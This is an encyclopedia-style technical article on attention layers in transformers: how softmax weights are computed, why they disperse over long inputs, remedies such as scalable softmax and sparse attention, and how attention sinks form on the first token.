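# Selective attention in artificial neural networks and how it fails

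## How an attention layer selects its inputs

In machine learning, attention is a weighted average over the parts of a network's input, with weights that depend on what the network is computing at that moment. For example, a translation network can give most of the weight to one source word while it produces one word of the translation, and to a different source word for the next. Attention is the central component of the transformer, the design used in most large language models and many image models. It allows a fact on the first page of a document to influence an answer that a language model writes after the last page.

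The same averaging also lets in irrelevant material. Language models miss a relevant sentence among similar ones, and they change their answers when someone adds unrelated text to a question. Researchers describe such failures in psychological terms, as distraction or lack of focus, but "attention" in a neural network refers only to a weighting operation. How closely it resembles attention in people and animals is an open question, and the concept of human attention is itself unsettled. Ekrem Aksoy's *Attention in the Human Brain and Its Applications in ML* (The Gradient, 2021) quotes the researcher Grace Lindsay describing attention as "far from a clear or unified concept".

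A short prompt supplies the terms for what a model should and should not use:

*The museum used to open at ten. It now opens at nine. Its roof is copper. When does the museum open?*

The correct answer depends on the second sentence, which is the evidence. A distractor is any part of the input that should not affect the answer, such as the sentence about the roof. The sentence about ten o'clock is a rival, a more troublesome kind of distractor that gives a different answer to the same question.

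### From tokens to weights

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words, pieces of words or patches of an image, and turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers). Every layer then adds its output to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Partway through the network, the vector at "nine" may also include information from earlier layers that this is an opening time and that it is current. Without that information, a later layer would have little to distinguish "nine" from "ten".

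Attention layers move information between positions, and the feed-forward layers that alternate with them process each position separately. At each position, an attention layer multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Loosely, the query encodes what kind of information is relevant to the token, the key encodes what other tokens' queries are matched against, and the value encodes what is passed on when another token attends to this one. These descriptions are only loose because training sets the numbers in the matrices and nobody assigns them a meaning.

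Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula that most later work uses:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all tokens, stacked with one row per token. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key: multiply the two vectors component by component and add up the results. The dot product is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions. Dividing it by √d, where d is the number of components in a query or key, gives the score, which many papers call a logit. Softmax then turns the scores for one query into positive weights that sum to one:

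weight of token i = exp(scoreᵢ) / [exp(score₁) + exp(score₂) + … + exp(scoreₙ)]

Finally, the multiplication by V adds up the value vectors, each in proportion to its weight.

The division by √d controls how selective the layer is at the start of training. If the components of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so its typical size is √d. With 64 components that is 8, and a gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight about 3,000 times the other. Without the division, softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token. Small changes to the scores would then barely change the weights, so the gradients used for training would be very small. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled dot products had done worse than a rival scoring method when d was large.

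### One query, three tokens

Suppose a query from the end of the museum prompt is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the only keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) at "nine", (1, 1, 1, −1) at "ten" and (1, 1, −1, −1) at "copper". The numbers are invented, and a real prompt has more tokens. The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Since d is 4, dividing them by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0.

The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

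Let the value at "nine" be (10, 0), where the first component favours the answer "nine", and let the value at "ten" be (0, 10), where the second favours "ten". The value at "copper" carries nothing about opening times, so it is (0, 0). The output is

0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 10) + 0.09 × (0, 0) ≈ (6.7, 2.4).

The evidence dominates, but the rival is in the output as well, and the share that went to "copper" has weakened both.

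The layer divides every score by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. Halving the temperature doubles the gaps between scores, so the best match gets a larger share of the weight.

| Temperature | Weight on "nine" | Weight on "ten" | Weight on "copper" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | (8.7, 1.2) |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | (6.7, 2.4) |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | (5.1, 3.1) |

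The tokens rank in the same order in every row. Temperature changes only how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest score. As it approaches zero, all the weight goes to "nine", and at very high temperatures each token gets about a third. The standard formula has no temperature control beyond the fixed √d, but training can produce the same effect by making queries or keys longer. For example, doubling a query's length doubles all its scores.

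Three properties of softmax matter for almost every way attention can fail. The first is that no weight is zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. Even at the sharpest setting in the table, "copper" keeps a small share of the weight. A thousand tokens like it would each get a share too, so the length of an input affects the weights.

The weights also always sum to one, so a head must distribute all of that weight among the tokens even when none matches the query. Much of it often goes to an attention sink, a token (often the first) that receives a large weight regardless of its meaning.

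The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 again, and so do scores of −98, −99 and −100. Softmax therefore compares tokens only with one another, not with a fixed standard of relevance, so three very poor matches get the same weights as three excellent ones if the gaps between their scores are the same.

### Heads, masks and positions

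A single set of weights gives each position one blend of the input, which works poorly when a token has to draw on both its grammatical subject and a date three paragraphs back. Transformers therefore run several attention units, called heads, in parallel in each layer, each with its own queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues (2017) used eight heads of 64 dimensions each in a network with a 512-dimensional residual stream, which took about as much computation as one full-size head. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies them by an output matrix. As Elhage and colleagues point out, this is equivalent to giving each head its own block of that matrix and adding the results to the residual stream separately, so the heads in a layer work independently. Newer models vary the arrangement to save memory but keep the 2017 formula inside each head. For example, *Gated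 Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a 15-billion-parameter baseline in which 32 query heads share four sets of keys and values.

Language models that generate text add a causal mask. Such a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and it would learn nothing useful if it could attend to the token it was predicting. The mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before softmax. Because the exponential of minus infinity is zero, these tokens get a weight of zero, which is the one exception to the rule that weights are never zero. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, always with weight 1. The mask also makes the order of a prompt matter. In the museum example, the question comes last, so its tokens can attend to the three sentences, but the sentences' tokens cannot attend to the question. The network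 has to encode "nine", "ten" and "copper" without information about which of them the user will ask for, and only the tokens of the question and those after it can use the question to select among them.

The attention formula does not account for word order, so shuffling the key-value pairs would not change a query's output. Vaswani and colleagues encoded order by adding to each token's vector a pattern of sine and cosine waves that depends on its position; vectors learned in training worked about as well. The most common method is now the rotary position embedding, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026). It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. A query at position 12 and a key at position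 9 are therefore three steps of rotation apart, as are a query at 112 and a key at 109, so position affects the dot product only through the distance between the tokens. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes that the rotation preserves each vector's length. But the score now depends on both a token's content and its distance from the query, which gives the token's location one way to influence the answer.

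### Where a head reads and what it writes

The query and key matrices determine where an attention head reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it then writes into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues separate the two with a thought experiment on small transformers that contain only attention layers. The model is run once to record all its attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen. The second run's output is a linear function of the input tokens, leaving aside a normalisation step that they ignore. All the nonlinearity in such a model therefore comes from selecting where to read.

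The separation causes errors in one-layer models. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". In both cases it attends to "keep" from a later position, and what it writes depends on "keep" alone. It cannot write "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", so it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of their toy models. A deeper network can correct them in a later layer, but every standard head has the same separation. Qiu and colleagues, working with a much larger model, also use the fact that the value and output matrices have no nonlinear step between them and so amount to a single linear map.

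An input can therefore receive a large weight and still have little effect on the output. In the museum example, "copper" would push the output toward neither hour even with a weight of 0.9, because its value is zero. This gap between weight and effect is the starting point of the dispute over how much one can infer about a model's decision from its attention weights.

### Where the operation came from

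*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced this kind of soft attention to translation. Translation networks of the time compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and generated the translation from that, and they did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues instead kept one vector per source word. Before each output word, a small network scored every source position, softmax turned the scores into weights, and the decoder received the weighted sum of the vectors. On English-to-French translation, with both networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) rose from 17.82 to 26.75. Attention may not account for the whole gain, because the new network also read the source sentence in both directions. The results by sentence length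 are better evidence that the fixed-length vector caused the trouble with long sentences, since the old design's scores fell steeply as sentences grew, while the new one's held up even at 50 words and beyond.

"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" also gives a linguistic argument for blending inputs. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", a network needs information from "man" to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'". A hard alignment that ties "the" to a single French word omits that information.

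In an account published by Turing Post, Bahdanau recalls that the idea was partly inspired by translation exercises at school, in which a student looks back and forth between two texts. He called the design RNNSearch, and Yoshua Bengio added the word "attention" in one of the final passes over the paper.

In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) applied the method to image captioning and compared two versions. Both compute a positive weight for each location in the image. Hard attention treats the weights as probabilities, draws one location at random and reads only that. Soft attention reads every location and takes the weighted average, which equals what hard attention would read on average over many draws. Hard attention is closer to the ordinary meaning of "selecting", but the random draw blocks the usual training method, which passes the error backwards through every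 step of the computation. Xu and colleagues had to estimate the gradient from samples and use several techniques to reduce fluctuations in the estimate. Soft attention can be trained in the usual way because every step is smooth.

The transformer kept soft attention but dropped the recurrent networks it had been used with, which process a sequence one step at a time. In self-attention, information can pass between any two tokens in a text in a single step, however far apart they are. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged that averaging over positions reduces the "effective resolution" of what a head can pick out, and they used several heads to counteract this.

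## Why attention weights spread out as inputs grow longer

Because softmax weights sum to one, each token's share tends to fall as the input gets longer. Suppose the museum prompt contained a thousand words like "copper", each with a score of 0. "Nine" and "ten" would keep their scores of 2 and 1, but the weight on "nine" would drop from 0.67 to 0.007. This effect is called dispersion, though some papers call it attention fading or attention dilution.

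### A ceiling on every weight

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that dispersion is unavoidable when scores stay within a fixed range. Call the gap between the highest and lowest score the spread. Among n tokens, no weight can exceed

e^(spread/temperature) / n.

In the softmax formula, the numerator is at most e^(highest score/temperature). Each of the n terms in the denominator is at least e^(lowest score/temperature), so their sum is at least n times that. Dividing the largest possible numerator by the smallest possible denominator gives a ceiling of e^(spread/temperature)/n on each weight, where the spread is the highest score minus the lowest. The same argument with "highest" and "lowest" exchanged gives a floor of e^(−spread/temperature)/n. If the spread has a fixed limit, every weight shrinks roughly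 as 1/n, including the weight on the best match.

Suppose one of n tokens scores 5 higher than each of the others, and the temperature is 1. That token's weight is e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1). For the weight to stay at 0.9, the token's exponentiated score must be nine times the sum of the others' exponentiated scores, so its lead must be ln(9(n − 1)).

| Tokens | Weight with a lead of 5 | Ceiling from the theorem | Lead needed for a weight of 0.9 |
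|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | none (the formula gives 14.8) | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 13.7 |

Each tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the lead the token needs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise shows in a lemma that the lead must grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so any fixed lead eventually becomes too small.

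Real scores are rarely equal. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) gives an exact expression for the target's weight in heads whose scores depend on distance, and the algebra holds for any scores. Among n tokens, the target's weight is 1/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average of e^(other score − target score) over the other tokens. Because of the exponential, tokens that score close to the target dominate this average. One token that scores 1 below the target takes as much weight as about 55 tokens that score 5 below it. The length of an input therefore matters less than the number of near matches it contains.

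### From one head to a whole transformer

A trained network computes its own scores, so in principle it could produce a wider spread for longer inputs. Veličković and colleagues showed that a standard transformer cannot keep doing this forever. Their argument follows the token vectors through the network:

1. The vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the network lie in a bounded region.
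2. Feed-forward layers are continuous functions, which turn a bounded region into another bounded region.
3. An attention layer takes weighted averages of value vectors, and an average cannot lie outside the region that contains the vectors.
4. The queries and keys are therefore bounded at every layer, and so are their dot products.

The limits in step 4 do not depend on n, so the ceiling applies to every head that attends to the whole input. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, continuous layers and a temperature above zero. Rotary position embeddings should not change the result, because they rotate queries and keys without lengthening them. The position method ALiBi does break the assumptions, because it subtracts a penalty that grows without limit with distance. If the penalty is 0.5 per step and the tokens are otherwise equal, the nearest one keeps a weight of at least 0.39 at any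 length. But the head stays focused only because distant tokens get almost no weight, so this does not help when the evidence is at the start of a long document.

Dispersion must also cause wrong answers at some input length. Suppose a network has to find the maximum of an input with one large number and many copies of a smaller one. Once the weight on the large number is too small for the computer's arithmetic to register, the head's output is the same as it would be without that number. The network then gives the same answer with or without the large number, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

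To observe this, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to report the class of the largest item in a set, using training sets of at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The decline is gradual and starts at set sizes far too small for arithmetic precision to be the cause. For accuracy to fall, the weight on the largest item only has to become small compared with the total weight on the other items.

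### How far the theorem reaches in practice

The theorem guarantees that focus fails at some length, but that length can be far longer than any real input. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma language models and measured the spread in every head. The average was 5.69 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.82 in the 7-billion-parameter one. With a spread of 5.69, no token out of 4,000 can get a weight above about 0.07. But the widest spreads in the two models were 14.78 and 32.74, and even a spread of 14.78 does not limit a token's weight until the input passes 2.6 million tokens. Most heads in these models therefore could not have singled out one token in that file, but a few could have done so in a far longer one.

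Training seems to limit the spread of the scores that go into the softmax. This spread is at most proportional to the product of the largest stretching factors of the query and key matrices, so a sharp head needs large parameters in those matrices. Veličković and colleagues argue that large parameters encourage overfitting, and that the training signal to widen the spread fades once the attention weights are sharp at the training lengths.

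The ceiling also applies to single tokens, not groups. If earlier layers copy the evidence into a tenth of all positions, a later head can collect it without singling out any one position. Several heads can also each pick up a little of the evidence and write it in the same direction, and a feed-forward layer can amplify the result. However, *DashAttention* (2026) proves that averaging the softmax weights of several heads gives weights that disperse too. Residual connections carry each token's own information past a dispersed layer, but a later head must still move it to the position where the model writes its answer.

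Small transformers can do surprisingly well despite this dispersion. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) trained four-layer models to look up values by their keys in sequences of 64 tokens. The ordinary softmax model was 97.8% accurate at 4,096 tokens, 80.2% at 16,384 and 3.0% at 65,536. Dispersion may have caused the drop, but only at lengths hundreds of times greater than in training.

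For some tasks, weights near 1/n are correct. A model that estimates what share of a thousand reviews are positive should weight them all about equally. Veličković and colleagues restrict their claim to "sharp" functions, whose output depends on a fixed number of inputs no matter how many there are. These include finding a maximum but not taking an average.

### Sharpening softmax as the input grows

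The simplest remedy would be to set the temperature to zero, so that the top-scoring token gets all the weight, but large transformers are hard to train this way. Switching to zero after training means that whenever the wrong token has the top score, it gets all the weight.

Veličković and colleagues tried a milder adjustment based on entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its weights. Entropy ranges from zero, when one token has all the weight, to ln n, when all n tokens share it equally. Their method lowers the temperature when entropy is high, using a curve fitted on the maximum-finding task. It does not remove the ceiling, and accuracy on that task rose only modestly, from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. The method also requires a second softmax calculation, and the curve did not carry over directly to a language model, where a number can span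 several tokens. After fine-tuning with the method, the smaller Gemma model improved on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks, though not on heapsort and bubble sort.

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) makes the sharpening depend on the input length n instead. Scalable-Softmax, or SSMax, multiplies every score by s·ln n before softmax, where each head learns its own s. This multiplier grows at the same rate as the score gap that an ordinary head would need to stay focused on one token. As n grows, a token whose score exceeds the next highest by more than 1/s gets a weight that approaches 1. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores is below 1/s, every weight approaches 0.

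For instance, with s = 0.43, the threshold is about 2.3. A token that leads all others by 5 gets a weight of 0.94 among ten tokens and 0.9996 among a thousand. A lead of 2 is below the threshold, so the weight falls from 0.45 among ten tokens to 0.17 among 100,000. Ordinary softmax would give the same token less than 0.0001 among 100,000.

Experiments also support the logarithm. Nakanishi let a model learn a separate multiplier for every input length up to 1,024, and the learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. He then trained 162-million-parameter models on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested whether they could retrieve a seven-digit number from a longer text. The SSMax model still found the number fairly reliably at about ten times the training length, while the standard model failed beyond short inputs. At 8,000 tokens, even the best heads in the standard model gave the number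 almost no weight.

Part of that gap probably reflects how well each model tolerates a change to its rotary embeddings. To prepare the models for long inputs, Nakanishi changed a setting of these embeddings by a factor of 50 without retraining, and the standard model then did worse even on short texts.

SSMax added only 144 parameters to the model and needs no special code, but it is hard to fit to existing models. Replacing softmax with SSMax after pretraining raised the error on short inputs and gave only part of the improvement in recall that came from training with it from the start. Switching to SSMax for the last eighth of pretraining did slightly better but still fell far short of using it throughout.

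### Weights of exactly zero

Dispersion depends on every token getting some weight, so another remedy is to let weights reach zero. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

weight of token i = max(0, scoreᵢ − τ)

The threshold τ is whatever makes the weights sum to one. In the museum example at temperature 2, the scores are 1 for "nine", 0.5 for "ten" and 0 for "copper". If all three tokens got some weight, then 1.5 − 3τ = 1, so τ would be 1/6 and "copper" would have a negative weight. "Copper" therefore gets zero weight. For the other two, 1.5 − 2τ = 1, so τ = 0.25 and the three weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 for the same scores.

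A thousand more tokens with a score of 0 would leave the sparsemax weights unchanged, while softmax would cut the weight on "nine" to 0.003. A thousand tokens like "ten", each with a score of 0.5, would lower the sparsemax weight on "nine" to just over 0.5 and share the remainder. If their scores equalled that of "nine", it would get only an equal share, about 0.001, because sparsemax gives zero weight to poor matches but not to equally good ones.

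The more general α-entmax has a setting, α, that moves between softmax and sparsemax:

weight of token i = max(0, (α − 1)·scoreᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

Setting α to 2 gives sparsemax, and as α approaches 1 the result approaches softmax. Adding a token to softmax always lowers the existing weights, but Vasylenko and colleagues proved that for any α above 1, those weights stay the same if the new token's score is low enough.

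In the researchers' tests, giving some tokens zero weight was not enough to keep accuracy high on long inputs. On the key-lookup task, α-entmax with α = 1.5 scored 66.8% at 16,384 tokens, below softmax at 80.2%. As the input grows, the highest score tends to stand farther above the rest, so a fixed threshold can discard too much. The researchers therefore multiplied the scores by a factor that depends on the input's length and content, and called the result ASEntmax. Each head can learn to strengthen or weaken its scores as the input grows. ASEntmax scored 99.0% at 16,384 tokens and 95.3% at 65,536, where SSMax had fallen to 26.7%.

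Language models with 420 million parameters showed a similar pattern. Vasylenko and colleagues trained them on 2,048-token inputs and tested them on finding a passkey in 16,000 tokens. Softmax succeeded in 0.8% of cases, α-entmax in 1.2%, SSMax in 75.2% and ASEntmax in 97.4%. Adjusting for length made most of the difference, and attention weights of exactly zero helped once that adjustment was in place. On a harder version of the task at 8,000 tokens, ASEntmax succeeded in only 25.4% of cases. Every method, including ASEntmax, failed completely at sorting sequences eight times longer than those in training.

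These functions are harder to run quickly. *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a model for tables, rejects alternatives to softmax partly because they cannot use FlashAttention, the widely used fast code for softmax attention. Vasylenko and colleagues used a separate program written for α-entmax. Their models performed about as well as softmax models on short inputs, so the extra engineering is mainly useful for long ones.

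### Subtracting one set of weights from another

"Differential Transformer" (Ye et al., 2024) introduces differential attention, in which each head uses softmax to compute two sets of weights from separate queries and keys, then subtracts a multiple of the second set from the first. The subtraction is meant to cancel weight that both sets give to irrelevant tokens, much as noise-cancelling headphones subtract background sound.

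Suppose the first set of weights is 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for "nine", "ten" and "copper", and the second is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Subtracting half of the second from the first leaves 0.57, −0.01 and −0.06. The distractors' weights are now close to zero, although both are negative and the three weights no longer add up to one. This method requires a second softmax calculation with its own queries and keys.

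Veličković and colleagues doubt that this avoids dispersion, because the subtraction happens after both softmax steps have spread their weights. If neither set of weights gives a token more than 0.001, the difference cannot exceed 0.001. The head may still work, because later normalisation can enlarge what remains if the distractors cancel more completely than the evidence does. But the cancellation must be very precise, since small leftovers from thousands of distractors can add up to more than the evidence. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) proposes a variant that also uses a threshold to make the weights sparse.

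### Retrieval from a million tokens

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) traced dispersion through a complete retrieval task. They filled a language model's input with up to 10,000 short documents, about a million tokens, each labelled with a four-digit code. The model had to answer a search query with the code of the right document, and many of the other documents were deliberately close matches. They fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which they called BlockSearch, on collections of 256 documents.

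On queries from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, BlockSearch chose the right document 95.8% of the time among 500 documents, 43.8% among 2,500 and 0.2% among 10,000. The task also became harder for a conventional retriever built from the same base model, which compares one vector per document with the query, but its accuracy fell less, from 95.5% to 20.2%.

To find out why, Gollapudi and colleagues examined the layer where the model settles on the first digit of its answer. As the number of documents grew from 500 to 10,000, the share of that layer's output that came from the right document fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total output shrank by only about a third because text from wrong documents contributed more. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in this layer still ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, but the model answered only 18.8% correctly. Some heads had found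 the right document but had not given it enough weight to determine the answer.

Dispersion in the strict sense of the theorem is a well-supported explanation for only part of the collapse. In the heads that retrieve documents, the odds of the right document against all the others fell by a factor of about 2,800. The collection grew 20 times larger, which explains a factor of 20. The other factor of 140 comes from the right document's scores falling relative to the rest. Each document attends only to itself in this design, so its keys hardly change when the collection grows. The fall in relative scores must therefore come mostly from the query, which earlier layers compute while processing the whole collection. Dispersion in those layers could have degraded the query, but the study does not test this.

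The researchers then compared remedies. Adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator barely helped, but SSMax and shortlisting both recovered most of the lost accuracy. Shortlisting ranks all documents by their attention scores partway through the network, and the later layers process only the 256 highest-scoring ones.

| Version | MS MARCO, 10,000 documents | HotpotQA, 10,000 documents | Natural Questions, 8,607 documents |
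|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| With SSMax | about 17% | 56.8% | 30.3% |
| With a shortlist | 18.8% | 78.5% | 34.6% |
| Conventional retriever | 20.2% | 79.5% | 39.6% |

Shortlisting did better than SSMax on all three sets of queries. With a shortlist, the later layers process only as many documents as they did in training, and on MS MARCO the shortlist included the right document for 96% of queries. With SSMax, the right document still got only about 2% of the weight in the layer described above. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SSMax, because the researchers added it to a pretrained model, and Nakanishi had found it weaker when added that way. Combining the two remedies made little difference on MS MARCO but helped a lot on LIMIT, a test that asks which person's biography lists a given item. Among 10,000 biographies, SSMax alone got 1.3% right, the conventional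 retriever 2.9%, and the combination 13.5%.

Shortlisting also cut the time per query from 4.5 seconds to 0.8. Memory remains a serious obstacle, because the model's stored keys and values took about 101 gigabytes, compared with 20 megabytes for the conventional index. The internal measurements come from two small models. Google's much larger Gemini-3-flash showed a similar fall in accuracy on MS MARCO, from 95.0% to 16.2%, but the researchers could not check whether the cause was the same because they had no access to its weights.

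### When weights become too concentrated

The opposite failure, which Zhai and colleagues (2023) called entropy collapse, occurs during training. Heads put nearly all their weight on very few tokens, and training becomes unstable, with an error that swings widely or grows without limit. Large query and key matrices produce large gaps between scores, which weaken the training signal just as unscaled dot products do. A small change in a token's score moves its weight about 250 times less when the weight is 0.999 than when it is 0.5. But if two large scores are close together, a small update can move almost all the weight from one token to the other and abruptly change the layer's output.

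Keeping the matrices small makes training steadier, but it also limits the spread of the scores, so the weights disperse at shorter input lengths.

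## Where attention goes when nothing is relevant

Attention heads also concentrate their weight in models that trained smoothly, often on a meaningless token. This token is called an attention sink, and in most language models it is the first token, usually a special marker that opens every input. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured sinks in Meta's Llama 3.1 models. In the largest, with 405 billion parameters, 78% of the 16,128 heads gave the opening marker at least 0.8 of their weight on average.

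*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a large attention weight but carries little information. Some language models also have sinks at punctuation marks or separators, and image models have them on patches of plain background.

### How a head switches itself off

An attention head's weights must sum to one, but the head can still add almost nothing to the residual stream if most of the weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero. The weighted average of the value vectors is then close to zero too.

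Suppose a head detects opening times, and its input is the marker at the start of the text followed by three unrelated words. The marker has a score of 4 and a value of zero, and each word has a score of 0. Softmax gives the marker a weight of 0.95 and each word 0.017, so the head outputs almost nothing. If "nine" replaces one of the words and scores 8, it gets a weight of 0.98 and the head passes on its value. Softmax has no fixed standard of relevance, but the marker's score provides one, because a token must score higher than the marker for the head to read it.

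Barbero and colleagues examined a head of this kind in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head gives it nearly all the weight. Otherwise the weight goes to the opening marker. In their example, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) describes a similar head that Guo and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B. This head spreads its weight in varied patterns over computer code but puts it on the first token of a Wikipedia article.

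Researchers had noticed such idle heads by 2019, but Xiao and colleagues (2023) named the attention sink and showed how much a model depends on it. They wanted to run language models on endless streams of text, and they saved memory by keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. This worked until the first few tokens dropped out of memory. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, then rose by orders of magnitude, as Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) recount in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* Keeping the first four tokens in memory as well solved the problem.

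The toy head shows why losing a meaningless token can do so much damage. Without the marker, the weight on each of the three unrelated words rises from 0.017 to 0.33, about 19 times as much. In a large model, hundreds of heads that had been adding almost nothing to the residual stream would start adding irrelevant material to it at once.

### Massive activations and the sink in GPT-2

A sink needs a key that matches almost any query. Sun and colleagues (2024) connected this to massive activations, a few components of the residual stream that can be thousands of times larger than the rest. Transformers usually rescale each vector to a standard size before an attention layer. If one component is 1,000 and the others are around 1, the others barely change the rescaled vector. The token's key and value then hardly depend on the text, so training can make the key match most queries and bring the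 value close to zero. Consistent with this, *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found that the sink token's value vector has much smaller variance than those of other tokens.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the whole process in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model:

1. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token. The first feed-forward layer turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations in a few components.
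2. In later layers, the key matrices turn those components into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias, a fixed vector that each head adds to all its queries.
3. The dot product of the query bias and this key is large. Since every query contains the same bias, the first position gets the same boost to its score from every token.

A test of this account changed one part of the model at a time and measured the average attention weight on the first token. It used 300 excerpts of ordinary text, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long.

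| Change to the model | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of the first two tokens | 0.035 |
| Swap their raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns that read the massive activations | 0.367 |
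| Zero three random columns instead | 0.563 |

The sink requires the first token's processed position signal, but which token comes first makes almost no difference. Moving that signal to another position moves the sink there. The query bias explains only part of the effect, since 45% of the weight remains without it.

This is good evidence about GPT-2, but it cannot explain attention sinks in general, because sinks also form in many newer models that have no query bias or use rotary embeddings instead of learned position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks form differently in different architectures, so a repair designed for one model may not work in another.

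### Why the first token

The causal mask makes the first token suitable as a sink. That token can attend only to itself, so later tokens cannot change its vector. Every later token can attend to it, whereas a token at position 500 is hidden from the 499 before it. If the model's input always starts with the same marker, every query can attend to a vector that is the same for every input.

*Attention Needs to Focus* supports this with experiments on models trained with a fixed mask token at a chosen position. When the mask token was at position 2, it became the sink, but when it was at about position 16 or later, the sink stayed on the first token. A fixed token far into the text has the right embedding, but attention layers mix earlier words into its vector, and the tokens before it cannot attend to it.

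Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with and without a fixed opening marker. When the marker always came first in training, 91% of heads gave it an average weight of at least 0.3. Removing it at test time eliminated the sinks and raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56, multiplying perplexity by about 130. In models trained without a fixed marker, 65% of heads formed a sink on whatever token came first, and the error was 2.70. A model therefore needs the marker only if it has learned to use it. The two kinds of model also had almost the same error despite the large difference in the number of first-token sinks, though this count excludes any sinks at other positions.

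### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that idle heads protect the model from over-mixing. Each attention layer adds a blend of other tokens' values to a token's vector, and repeated blending can make all the vectors alike. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to stirring paints until the swirls become a single colour. If "nine" and "ten" ended up with nearly the same vector, no later layer could select between them. Residual connections slow the mixing because each token keeps its own vector in the sum, and idle heads slow it further.

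Barbero and colleagues made this argument precise with an upper limit on how much a small change to one token's input can alter another token's final vector. The change travels through the layers along many paths. Each path contributes at most the product of the attention weights along it, multiplied by a constant that depends on the layers. With one head per layer and a weight of 0.95 on the marker, ordinary tokens share the remaining 0.05, so a two-step path between them contributes at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 before multiplying by the constant. No path can carry the change through the marker, because the marker attends only to itself. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real model changing a token also changes the weights.

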